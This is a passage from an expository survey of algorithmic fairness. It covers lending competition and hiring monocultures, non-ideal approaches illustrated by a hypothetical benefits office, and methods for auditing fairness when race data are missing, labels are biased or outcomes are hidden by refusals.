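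Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Fairness under Competition*, explain how this can happen in lending. They ask what share of good borrowers in each group gets at least one offer. Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of good borrowers in both groups, so both satisfy equal opportunity. For Group A they use separate models whose mistakes are independent, and only 4% of good borrowers are unlucky twice. For Group B they lack data, so both buy the same model from a supplier and refuse the same 20%. A good borrower can then get a loan somewhere 96% of the time in Group A and 80% of the time in Group B. In general, the gap is

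σ₁σ₂ × |ρ(a) − ρ(b)|

Here ρ is the correlation between the two lenders' decisions about good borrowers in a group, and σ is √(β(1 − β)) for a lender that wrongly refuses a share β of those borrowers. In the example, the gap is 0.4 × 0.4 × 1, or 16 percentage points. The gap would be the same if the lenders' mistakes were independent but everyone in Group A could apply to both lenders while each person in Group B could apply to only one.

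Gradwohl and colleagues also tested debiasing on data from about 890,000 Lending Club loans, comparing people with and without mortgages because the data did not include race or sex. With 100,000 training examples, making each of two competing models fairer on its own widened the gap between the groups across the market in 16% to 30% of runs, depending on how the models differed. These figures count every increase, including ones few borrowers would notice, such as a rise from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points in one run.

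Competition can also narrow a gap between groups. In simulations from *Systemic Fairness* (Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad, 2023), a second lender with a lower threshold gave disadvantaged borrowers another chance and reduced the difference in true positive rates. With 20 lenders, the difference was small if everyone applied to all of them, but it grew when disadvantaged borrowers applied to only three, chosen at random. Additional lenders help most when borrowers can reach them and the lenders make different mistakes.

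*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers that used Pymetrics, the vendor that had advertised its system as free of bias. Applicants played online games, and a model either recommended them or did not. Overall, Pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 90%, which passes the 80% rule. But 10.6% of individual positions failed the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race, and Bommasani and colleagues think the true extent of the disparities is probably greater.

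They also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions got no recommendation at all, more than independent decisions would produce. An earlier experiment sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and found about as many complete rejections as independent decisions would produce. The comparison is imperfect because that experiment measured callbacks for entry-level jobs. But when Bommasani and colleagues had 495 models score 939 applicants, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, so the repeated rejections do not mean that Pymetrics's models would reject some people for every job.

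An employer that sees only its own applicants cannot know which of them every other Pymetrics client has also rejected. Pymetrics had the scores from all its clients, so it was much better placed than any one employer to notice these shared rejections and do something about them.

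## What does a non-ideal approach do instead?

A non-ideal approach starts from a complaint about an actual injustice. In Anderson's procedure in *The Imperative of Integration*, an investigator checks whether the complaint is justified, identifies what causes the problem, and works out which people or institutions could change it. Ideals come later, as possible solutions that Anderson treats as hypotheses. People test them by putting them into practice and revise them if the original complaint remains or worse ones appear.

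Racial integration, the ideal she defends in that book, is a hypothesis in this sense. She recommends it because she traces many of the disadvantages of Black Americans to segregation, so evidence that integrated schools and workplaces did not reduce those disadvantages would count against it. A lender could treat equal approval rates the same way. It would adopt them because it expected borrowers in Group B to end up better off, follow those borrowers for a few years, and drop the policy if they did not.

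Fazelpour and Lipton say that decision-makers who apply this procedure to a model need to know how a disparity arose and what each available intervention would do about it. Knowing one doesn't guarantee knowing the other. A lender may be sure that low wages explain a gap in repayment and still not know whether cheaper loans would help.

### A benefits office

Suppose a public benefits office registers 1,000 unemployed people a year and has 200 places on a course that helps them retrain and get professional licences. A model estimates each person's risk of still being out of work in a year, and the office gives the places to those at highest risk. Group B makes up 300 of the 1,000 people but gets only 20 of the places, and some of its members complain.

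An engineer using the standard method might choose demographic parity as the metric. She finds that 26% of Group A and 7% of Group B get places, and sets a separate cut-off for each group so that 20% of each group gets a place. Under this method, her work is finished because the gap is now zero.

A non-ideal investigation would begin by asking claimants and caseworkers why people stay unemployed. Suppose it finds three situations.

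| Claimants | Group A | Group B | Still unemployed after a year without the course | Still unemployed after a year with the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term illness | 180 | 20 | 80% | 75% |
| Qualifications that employers do not recognise | 80 | 120 | 50% | 25% |
| Everyone else | 440 | 160 | 15% | 10% |

The model predicted risk correctly, since people with long-term illnesses are the most likely to stay unemployed. But the course helps them very little and does much more for people whose qualifications employers do not recognise, most of whom are in Group B.

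| Who gets the 200 places | Share of Group A | Share of Group B | Cases of long-term unemployment prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at highest risk | 26% | 7% | 10 |
| Those at highest risk in each group, in equal shares | 20% | 20% | 18 |
| Those whom the course helps most | 11% | 40% | 50 |

Demographic parity improves on the original policy only because the 40 places it moved to Group B happened to go to people with unrecognised qualifications. The policy that prevents the most unemployment reverses the gap between the groups and makes it larger than it was under the original policy, which people complained about.

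The office would then ask who can act on the causes. A licensing board could recognise the qualifications, and many people would then not need the course. The office cannot order the board to do this, but it can show the board its figures. The office also has to consider the 200 ill claimants, who are the worst off and would now get nothing. They may need something other than a course, such as adapted jobs or a more secure benefit. Because the new policy is a hypothesis, the office would check a year later whether it had worked.

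### Predicting risk and predicting benefit

The office would find the last column of the first table hard to fill in, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the course. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that institutions often treat such decisions as problems of prediction when they should also estimate the effects of intervening. Let Y(0) be 1 if a claimant would still be unemployed after a year without the course, and let Y(1) be 1 if the same claimant would still be unemployed after taking it. The office's model estimates

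risk(x) = P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x)

but the good that a place does is

benefit(x) = P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x) − P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x)

Ill claimants have a risk of 80% and a benefit of five percentage points, while people with unrecognised qualifications have a risk of 50% and a benefit of 25 points. A more accurate model of risk would still rank ill claimants first, even though they benefit less.

Sometimes a decision-maker only needs a prediction of risk. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, because umbrellas work for everyone and do not affect the weather. A programme in Los Angeles uses predictions to offer cash to people at risk of soon losing their homes. If the money helps almost all of them, finding the people at risk is most of the task. But a doctor choosing a drug also needs to know whether the patient would do better with it than without it.

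American unemployment offices have faced the same problem as the imaginary office. Under a scheme called Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services, the offices score claimants from 1 to 20 by how long each is likely to draw benefits, and require high scorers to attend employment and training services. Liu and colleagues cite a 2003 study by the economist Dan Black and others, which found that claimants' predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped them.

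An office could still have good reason to help the people at highest risk first. People who stay unemployed longest are probably among the worst off, and the office may owe them help even if they benefit less from it than others would. Liu and colleagues accept this, but they want officials to defend that priority as a moral choice instead of assuming that the neediest people also gain the most.

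Choosing by benefit can also have uncomfortable results. Cook County, Illinois, used predicted risk to recommend which defendants should be released under electronic monitoring. Liu and colleagues estimate that monitoring reduced missed court dates more, on average, for white non-Hispanic defendants than for others. A rule based on benefit would therefore tend to recommend monitoring for more white defendants, and the county would still have to decide whether to jail the defendants not recommended for monitoring or release them without it.

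Estimating benefit from past records requires strong assumptions. Among people with the same recorded features, who took the course must have been as good as random, and each such group must include both people who took it and people who didn't. One person's place must also have no effect on another person's outcome. If caseworkers chose the claimants who seemed keenest, the course will look better than it is. If people who finish it take jobs that other claimants would have got, the office has achieved less than estimated. A lottery for places would remove the bias from caseworkers' choices, but not the bias from competition for jobs.

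### More places or a better model?

So far the office has taken its 200 places as fixed. With 400, it could offer the course to everyone with an illness or an unrecognised qualification. That would prevent 60 cases of long-term unemployment, and nobody would have to decide who gets priority. A fairness constraint doesn't address whether to pay for more places or for a better model.

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compared the two with what he calls the prediction-access ratio. It is the gain from a small increase in the number of people served, divided by the gain from a small improvement in prediction. In his simplest model, the benefit of an intervention varies across the population along a bell curve, and the ratio is roughly γ/α. Here α is the share of the population that gets the intervention and γ is the correlation between predicted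 and actual benefit. Expanding access is the better use of money when

(cost of expanding access) / (cost of improving prediction) < γ/α

Suppose a model explains 4% of the variation in benefit, so γ is 0.2, and a programme reaches 5% of the population. The ratio is 4. Expanding the programme is the better choice unless it costs more than four times as much as a comparable improvement in the model. When few people get help, the next person on the list will probably benefit too, even if the ranking is crude.

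Many public programmes aim to reach the people in greatest need instead of maximising the total benefit. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, adapted the ratio to this aim. Let V be the share of the worst-off people whom an office finds when it screens a share α of the population with a model that explains a share R² of the variation in outcomes. For an improvement of size Δ in either, the ratio is

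[V(α + Δ, R²) − V(α, R²)] / [V(α, R² + Δ) − V(α, R²)]

As before, the office should expand access if the ratio of costs is lower than this value. Assuming normally distributed outcomes and errors, they proved that this value is at least 1 for small improvements when the model explains between 15% and 85% of the variation, the worst off make up between 3% and 50% of the population, and the office screens no more people than there are worst off. Better prediction matters most when the model explains almost none of the variation, or when it explains nearly all of it and the office can screen exactly as many people as are in need.

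They tested these ideas on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical of social prediction. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the highest predicted risk found 28% of these cases, and screening 25% found 56%. To find three quarters of them, an employment office would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers. A decision tree four questions deep was between 1% and 8% worse than the full model at finding the people in need. The tree fits on one sheet of paper, and a caseworker could easily explain it to a claimant.

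These results apply only to interventions that benefit the people who receive them, so they do not cover detention in bail cases. Perdomo also assumes that planners know their costs, but the cost of a new data system may be harder to estimate than the salary of another caseworker. Because the ratio does not distinguish between groups, an office could find three quarters of the worst off and still miss most of those in Group B. Finding people is also useful only if the office can offer them something that helps. The benefits office easily found its ill claimants, but the course it gave them barely worked.

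### Six approaches

Sahlgren describes six ways of doing non-ideal work in fair machine learning, and the benefits office combined a few of them.

| Approach | Question for the researcher | What the benefits office might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negativist | What is wrong here, and what causes it? | Find out why so few people in Group B get places |
| Comparativist | Which of the available options is fairest? | Compare the model with the caseworkers' own choices |
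| Transitional | Which step now would make a fairer system possible later? | Reserve places for Group B until the licensing board changes its rules |
| Attentive to history | Which past wrongs shaped the data? | Check whether staff used to steer Group B away from training |
| Attentive to deployment | What happens between a prediction and its effect on people? | Test whether caseworkers follow the model's list |
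| Partial compliance | What should we do if others neglect their duties? | Plan for employers who ignore the new licences |

Researchers have tried most of these approaches. Sahlgren cites Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell as an example of negativism. They want the field to study what causes unfairness before trying to formalise fairness. Michelle Lee and Luciano Floridi are comparativists, because they judge a lending model by whether it improves on the existing process in several respects, even if gaps remain. Lily Hu and Yiling Chen take a transitional approach. In their labour market model, employers who temporarily consider group membership can bring about an equality that group-blind hiring then maintains.

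Deployment matters because people may ignore a tool's recommendations. In one experiment, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the employment programme with the largest estimated effect for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. Sahlgren uses the simulated job market in which only some employers complied as an example of work on partial compliance.

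An office can combine these approaches, as Sahlgren recommends, but they sometimes conflict. A comparativist would adopt a model slightly fairer than the caseworkers. Someone planning a transition might reject it if the contract committed the office to ranking people by risk for ten years.

### Judging a policy over time

Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks, in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, argue that people should judge the whole sequence of actions and conditions that a policy sets in motion, which they call its trajectory. They were partly replying to the political theorist Jon Elster, who thought the effects of allocation rules were so hard to foresee that institutions should remove known biases from their procedures and then "let the chips fall where they may". But Elster also wanted someone to be able to overturn bad results, and Fazelpour and colleagues point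 out that this person would have to evaluate outcomes.

They compare trajectories in three respects, beginning with temporal dynamics. One policy may quickly bring an office close to fairness, while another takes years and gets closer. Adding up the good and bad at each moment does not show which is better, because an early step may be worth taking for what people learn from it. In a clinical trial, for example, some patients miss out on the better treatment so that doctors can treat later patients well. The benefits office would be making a similar choice if it allocated places by lottery for a year. But the people who lose out have a claim to consideration, and nobody should dismiss their losses as simply necessary for progress.

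A policy is robust if it works under many different conditions. Suppose a plan that relies on the licensing board would prevent 50 cases of long-term unemployment if the board cooperated and five if it did not. Another plan, which the office could carry out alone, would prevent 30 either way. Relying on the board has the higher expected value if the chance of cooperation is above about 56%. Fazelpour and colleagues think that institutions can rarely estimate such chances well, and that this gives institutions a moral reason to prefer the more robust plan.

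It is harder to say how much bad behaviour a robust policy should take as given. Fazelpour and colleagues imagine a hiring algorithm for a customer-facing job in a very racist society. The better-qualified of two applicants belongs to a minority, and the customers' racism would make it harder for her to succeed. An algorithm that ranks her lower may predict her performance correctly, but the employer goes along with the racism by using it. If the algorithm ignores the customers' racism, her poor appraisals could damage her career and end up in the training data for the next version.

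Representation concerns what people include when they model the situation. An office that leaves the licensing board out of its model will never consider changing the board's rules, so the choice of model is partly a moral one. Fazelpour and colleagues recommend maintaining several perspectives, including those of people with different aims.

The framework has no general rule for weighing speed against robustness, or present people's losses against future gains, so two officials could accept it and still choose opposite policies. It is more useful for deciding what to find out before choosing a policy than for making the choice.

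### Changing the conditions around a decision

Green aims more specifically to reduce social hierarchies such as racial subordination. His method, substantive algorithmic fairness, has three steps. First, reformers ask whether a disparity reflects such a hierarchy and whether the decision makes it worse. If neither is true, they can use the ordinary metrics. Otherwise, they take the second step and consider Green's two ways to avoid the conflict between metrics. The relational response reduces the disparity before the decision, and the structural response reduces the harm after it. Reformers consider whether an algorithm would help only in the last step.

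In the case of bail, Green argues that the racial difference in reoffending results from past and present oppression, and that detention makes the oppression worse. Access to education, welfare and affordable housing reduces crime, so extending it could narrow the difference. Courts could also jail fewer people. According to Green, several American jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Under this approach, algorithms have different uses. Several states use them to clear old criminal records, and courts could use predictions to offer high-risk defendants support instead of detention.

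A judge deciding a defendant's case can do little of this. Green's advice is mostly for policymakers, and he expects opponents of structural reform to contest the answers at every step. To choose among reforms, he borrows tests from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. Reformers list the changes that would be desirable, keep those that would work, and pursue those that could win enough support. His method can therefore lead to different reforms in two places that have the same injustice but different politics.

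Davis and colleagues propose algorithmic reparation, which directs resources to people whom society has denied them. Their approach and a policy based on benefit might both give most of the benefits office's places to Group B, but for different reasons. If the licensing board recognised everyone's qualifications tomorrow, the course would do less for Group B and the argument from benefit would weaken, but the argument from reparation would remain because people in Group B would still have lost years of earnings.

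American law limits what a reparative model can do. Green notes that antidiscrimination law would generally bar proposals that let the same score mean different things for different groups. Explicitly setting a higher risk threshold for Black defendants would often count as disparate treatment, meaning treating people differently because of a protected attribute. The benefits office could instead prioritise anyone with unrecognised qualifications, whatever their group. This would probably carry less legal risk, but it would miss people in Group B whose disadvantage took another form.

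### Designing the office

Organisations still have to operate while these reforms are under way. Narayanan wants researchers to study how to design "algorithmic bureaucracies", organisations in which managers set policy, software carries out part of it, and front-line staff deal with individual cases. He thinks many technologists wrongly imagine that in such organisations policymakers state their goals, an algorithm finds the policy that best achieves them, and the staff apply it.

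Narayanan's main objection comes from *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, a 1959 paper by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom argued that administrators discover what they value by comparing and choosing between particular policies, rather than settling their values first and then looking for a policy. An official cannot say in general how much accuracy she would give up for speed, because it depends on how much of each is at stake in a given case.

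The managers of the benefits office, for example, might say they care about both need and benefit, which would not help the engineer. She could instead show them three policies. Giving all 200 places to ill claimants would prevent ten cases of long-term unemployment, giving them all to people with unrecognised qualifications would prevent 50, and an even split would prevent 30. The managers could choose one without first agreeing on a formula.

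Machine learning usually requires the formula in advance. If nobody has agreed on one, engineers may pick whatever is technically convenient. Narayanan reports that the shift to algorithms for allocating donated organs put overall benefit, such as the number of lives saved, ahead of other values. He considers this a massive change in medical ethics, and it happened with little public debate. He proposes that the people affected and those in charge look at the policies that different models would produce and work out a compromise that the public can understand. An office might also combine predictions with simple categories, for example by giving priority to parents of young children.

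Front-line staff also need some discretion, because no policy covers every case. Judges who override risk scores often do so for moral reasons that the designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. Narayanan would also count the cost of the staff who explain decisions and hear appeals. A slightly more accurate model may not be worth having if it makes their work much harder.

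Lindblom's method can disadvantage people who have no part in the decision. Managers who compare only the policies they have thought of may never consider Group B's complaint, and if they do not state their priorities, nobody can hold them to account. The explicit public goals that Narayanan demands would help, but Lindblom doubted that officials could state such goals except "roughly and vaguely".

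### What the procedure costs

An engineer with the right records can calculate a parity gap in an afternoon. The benefits office would need more than a year to learn whether its new policy worked, because it has to wait to see who is still unemployed. To imitate a system in use from 2015, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues trained their model on people who had become unemployed in 2010 and 2011, so that the outcomes would be known by then. Meanwhile, the claimants who complained are waiting for places, so the office might reasonably equalise the shares for now, as long as it keeps investigating.

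The office may also never learn enough about causes. Elster warned that when the right causal model is uncertain, officials who already favour a policy can look for a model that supports it. This is harder under the standard method, because once an office has chosen a parity metric, anyone with the counts can check the result. An office that takes a non-ideal approach could keep some of this advantage by publishing its assumptions and continuing to report the gap.

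Better data would not settle whether ill claimants should come first, or how much the office owes Group B for past exclusion. The engineer has no authority to decide these questions. She can choose the model's features and perhaps its thresholds, but she cannot fund 200 more places or change the licensing board's rules. She can give her manager the table of policies and explain what each would do. If the manager only wants to pass an audit, the engineer may have to build the version with equal shares.

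## How can fairness be assessed when the data are incomplete or biased?

Even giving two groups equal shares of the places on a course requires knowing who belongs to which group. Checking equalised odds also requires knowing what happened to everyone, including the people the office turned away, and assuming that next year's claimants will resemble this year's. Organisations rarely have all of this information. Researchers have developed methods for each gap, and each method replaces the missing facts with an assumption.

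### When nobody recorded the group

American credit card companies and car lenders have to show that they do not discriminate by race, but they generally cannot require applicants to state their race. Auditors therefore estimate it, usually by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For a race r, a surname s and an area g,

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the auditor scales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area. The products are in the ratio 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 to 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.6/2.2, or about 73%. The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false if, for example, relatives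 live near each other.

An auditor who knows only the probability that an applicant belongs to each group can assign the applicant to a group when that probability passes a threshold. Alternatively, the auditor can weight by probability, counting someone with a 73% chance of being Black and a 27% chance of being white as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how each approach can go wrong. In one example, a lender approves everyone from a rich neighbourhood, where 70 applicants are in Group A and 30 in Group B, and refuses everyone from a poor neighbourhood, where 30 are in Group A and 70 in Group B. The true approval rates are 70% for Group A and 30% for Group B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who knows only the addresses and uses a threshold of one half will put everyone from the rich neighbourhood in Group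 A and everyone from the poor one in Group B, and find a gap of 100 points. In this example, weighting by probability gives the correct gap of 40 points.

Weighting gives the exact gap here because the lender treats neighbours the same whatever their group. If the lender also favours Group A within each neighbourhood, weighting attributes part of that advantage to Group B and understates the gap. Weighting therefore understates one of the plainest forms of discrimination, treating neighbours differently because of their race.

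Chen and colleagues studied roughly 17 million American mortgage applications, estimating race from the census tract alone. Assigning each applicant a race by a probability threshold overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting applicants by their race probabilities understated them. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a similar result for small-business loans. Weighting with BISG put the gap in approval rates at 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points when researchers estimated race from images. The second figure also relies on estimated race, so it can't be treated as the true gap.

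Since the errors have predictable directions, an auditor can use them to bracket the true gap. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues pair the weighted estimate with the slope from a regression of approvals on the probability of group membership. Suppose the rich neighbourhood now has 90 applicants from Group A and ten from Group B, and the poor one has the reverse. The lender approves 80% of Group A and 70% of Group B in the rich neighbourhood, and 50% and 40% in the poor one.

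| Method | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| True group membership | 34 |
| Threshold | 38 |
| Weighting | 30.4 |
| Regression slope | 47.5 |

The true gap lies between the last two figures if two relationships have the same sign: the one between group and approval among people with the same estimated probability, and the one between estimated probability and approval within each group. Both are positive here. An auditor can check the signs on a small sample of people who have stated their race. In tests on voter records, Elzayn and colleagues used stated race for 1% of 150,000 people, and their ranges were on average 3.8 times narrower than those of an earlier method. The earlier method needed fewer assumptions, but its ranges were too wide to show which group was worse off.

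Another method, BIRDiE, gives a single corrected figure instead of a range. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proved that this is possible if surname is unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race, area and other recorded characteristics. The assumption would fail if an employer rejected people because their names sounded foreign.

Many auditors put estimated race into a regression as if it were people's actual race. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested this practice on about 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose stated race is public, using car insurance premiums for their postcodes. Black voters faced premiums $2.66 higher than white voters did when the analysis used stated race, and $3.42 higher when it used estimated race.

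Errors in the estimated races affected the measured difference in two opposite ways. The estimates placed about 82,000 white voters in the Black group and 140,000 Black voters in the white group, which alone would have reduced the difference to $1.71. But the mistakes were not random, because a white voter wrongly classed as Black is likely to live in a mostly Black area. If premiums are higher there, the error makes the Black group's premiums look higher than they are. The data probably exaggerate this second effect, because Xin and colleagues had only average premiums for each combination of postcode, age and sex. An auditor who did not know the voters' stated races could not have told which effect was larger.

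Missing group labels may also matter less than the audit's own instability. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that recommend one of several debiasing methods. Hiding group labels from the methods changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels but a new random seed, which also changed the sample of people, changed it in 54%. So when a recommendation changes after data go missing, readers also need to know how often it changes when the labels are complete. However, Tomar measured the results with the true labels, so the comparison leaves out the measurement errors that estimating race would add.

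### When the label records the wrong thing

American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied a widely used one and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care. The health system spends less on Black patients because they have less access to care, so their risk scores understated how ill they were. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

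An audit that compared the scores with actual costs could easily have missed this, because cost seemed a good stand-in for health by some measures of accuracy. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with a second measure, signs of uncontrolled illness. This method works only if the second measure is less biased than the first. Medical records could also understate the illnesses of people who seldom see a doctor, and the comparison would then understate the bias. The figures come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, and may not apply elsewhere.

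Courts have no direct measure of reoffending. The risk assessment tool COMPAS predicts rearrest instead, but police do not arrest everyone who reoffends. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) traces the tool's bias to the human decision to use rearrest as a substitute for reoffending. Designers could predict only arrests for violent crime, which are a better guide to behaviour, but these are much rarer, so the model would have fewer examples to learn from.

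Developers could respond to biased data by removing some information from the model. Suppose people in two neighbourhoods commit crimes at the same rate, but police patrol one of them more heavily. Adding the neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime. Engineers usually expect more data to help, and a test against arrest records would wrongly confirm this. Recognising that the neighbourhood should be removed requires knowing that policing differs more than offending does, which cannot be determined from the arrest records.

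*Recovering from Biased Data* proved that a fairness constraint can sometimes undo the effects of faulty labels. In more recent experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), uncorrected mislabelling of a disadvantaged group harmed fairness considerably more than leaving members of the group out of the training data. Even when the mislabelling was fairly mild, excluding the group altogether gave better results on equal opportunity than including it. Collecting more data about the people a model treats unfairly may therefore make the model less fair if those people are mislabelled.

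Some auditors look for bad labels without any second measure. They train a model on the existing labels and examine the cases where its predictions and the labels disagree. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested this method on images in which people had outlined objects, and the method detected moderate bias against a subgroup. It became less sensitive when the model learned those people's systematic mistakes. If nearly every label for a group is wrong in the same way, the model's predictions may not disagree with the labels at all.

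### When refusals hide the outcome

A lender sees outcomes only for the people it approved. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, and they can make a fairness audit meaningless. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that an auditor who measures equal opportunity only among accepted applicants will always find a gap of zero. The true positive rate among these applicants is 100% in every group, however many good borrowers the lender turned away.

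Without further assumptions, the auditor can only place the true positive rate within a wide range. In the original lending table, the lender approved 18 people in Group B who repaid, and refused 70 others. If none of the 70 would have repaid, the true positive rate is 100%. If all of them would have, it is 18 in 88, or 20%. For Group A, the range is 38% to 100%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) recommends evaluating a model across every such possibility that the data allow, instead of reporting one figure.

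Assumptions about how the lender chose its customers narrow the range. If refused applicants would have repaid no more often than approved ones, at most 42 of the 70 refused applicants in Group B were good borrowers. Group B's rate is then at least 30%, and Group A's is at least 50%. The two ranges still overlap, so the auditor cannot tell which group the lender treats worse. The assumption also depends on the lender having judged each group competently.

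Valdrighi and colleagues instead use a second model to predict which refused applicants would have repaid, and the auditor computes the metric as if those predictions were facts. In the table, 12 of the 70 refused applicants in Group B would have repaid, and the true positive rate was 60% in both groups. If the second model predicts that 26 would have repaid, Group B's rate appears to be 18 in 44, or 41%, and the lender seems unfair. If it predicts that two would have repaid, the rate appears to be 18 in 20, or 90%. The second error is more dangerous, because a lender with a low opinion of Group B will conclude that it wrongly refused almost no one in that group.

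The method limits this error by testing the second model on people the lender accepted, giving most weight to those who resemble the people it refused. This requires every kind of applicant to have had some chance of approval, so the method encourages the lender to approve some people it would otherwise turn down. Approval must also have depended only on recorded features. If a loan officer also considered an applicant's manner, the accepted people may differ from the refused ones in ways no weighting can correct. On partly simulated data, the method came close to the fairness and performance of a lender that could see every outcome.

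The simplest remedy is to make some decisions at random. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of taxpayers each year, so researchers can see how much tax people owe even when their returns did not look suspicious. A lender could likewise approve a small random sample of applicants, although some would default and damage their credit.

### When the population changes

A model can lose a parity after its designers have finished work on it. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines what happens when base rates change but good and bad borrowers in each group otherwise look the same as before. A group's approval rate is

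P(Ŷ = 1) = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

where p is the group's base rate, and TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. Suppose a lender satisfies demographic parity by approving half of each group. In Group B, where p is 30%, it approves 85% of good borrowers and 35% of bad ones. A factory closes, and p falls to 20%. The approval rate drops to 45%, and the lender now has a gap of five points without having changed its model.

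Equalised odds still holds exactly after such a change, because the true positive rate is calculated only among borrowers who repay and the false positive rate only among those who default. But this requires the borrowers in each group to have the same kinds of credit records as before. If the closure causes people with excellent records to default, their high scores no longer show that they will repay, and the false positive rate rises too.

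*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) defines a fair model as one whose predictions stay close to a target level however the mix of groups changes. Engineers can train a model to meet this definition without knowing where an organisation will use the model, which is useful to a company that sells the same product in many cities. The guarantee covers changes in how many people belong to each group, but not changes in what happens to the people within a group, such as those caused by a factory closure.

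It is not obvious that a lender should keep its approval rates level in such a case. If it restores parity automatically every month, it may make loans that the newly unemployed cannot repay, and perhaps nobody will notice that Group B's circumstances have changed.

### How much bias would overturn a verdict?

An auditor who suspects several of these faults but cannot correct them can use sensitivity analysis to estimate how severe they would have to be to change the conclusion. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) presents a general version of this method for fairness metrics.

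The auditor first draws a causal graph of how the recorded data differ from the facts, for example with an arrow from group membership to errors in the label. Next, the auditor assumes an amount of bias, such as the share of labels that are wrong. A computer then searches all the causal models that fit both the data and the assumptions, and finds the largest and smallest values the fairness metric could have. Repeating this with larger assumed amounts of bias shows how much bias would make the original verdict unreliable.

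Suppose that up to five of the 100 repayment labels for Group B in the lending table are wrong, and nobody knows which.

| Measure for Group B | Recorded value | Possible true values |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 30% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 51% to 72% |
| Precision | 60% | 43% to 77% |

The approval rate does not depend on the label, so label errors cannot affect it. Precision varies most because all five errors could fall among the 30 people the lender approved. Fawkes and colleagues found the same order when they trained three kinds of model on 14 standard fairness datasets. Demographic parity was the most robust metric, followed by equalised odds and then predictive parity.

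They looked for three kinds of bias in those datasets. Labels might be proxies for something else, some people or outcomes might be missing, or the organisation's other policies might have affected the outcome. For example, a bank that charges one group higher interest makes repayment harder for that group and then records more defaults. Every dataset had at least one of these biases, and about 60% had all three. For a model trained to satisfy equalised odds on a well-known income dataset, the data were consistent with the largest possible violation of equalised odds if 5% of labels were wrong and 5% of people were missing.

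That is a worst case, in which every error falls where it distorts the measured gap the most. The model may still have been fair, but an auditor who reports a small gap is assuming that the errors do not hide a larger one. A more informative answer requires assumptions about where the errors fall, and these can also be wrong.

Suppose every reoffence recorded in the COMPAS data really happened, and the only errors are reoffenders who were never caught. Fawkes and colleagues showed that if, within each racial group, whether reoffenders are caught is unrelated to their risk score or the characteristics behind it, the measured false negative rate is exactly right, however many were missed. This is because the reoffenders who were caught are a representative sample of all reoffenders in their group. But if police watch people with long records more closely, and those people also have high scores,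 the sample is not representative and the measured rate is unreliable. Fawkes and colleagues therefore advise starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding them one at a time, to see which one produces the reassuring result.

Demographic parity's robustness is also a poor reason to choose it, because the metric ignores outcomes and so does not detect loans that borrowers cannot repay.

### Better data and the same goal

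Most of these methods keep parity as the goal. Elzayn and colleagues use their brackets to train models whose disparity stays below a set limit, and Valdrighi and colleagues have a lender maximise its reward while keeping the gap within a limit. Even if the methods worked perfectly, they would give the lender only an accurate copy of the lending table, which does not show what caused the gap or what closing it would do.

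In Tomar's simulations, setting group-specific thresholds for equalised odds usually narrowed the gap between groups by levelling down. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both overall and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. This happened even when the group labels were complete.

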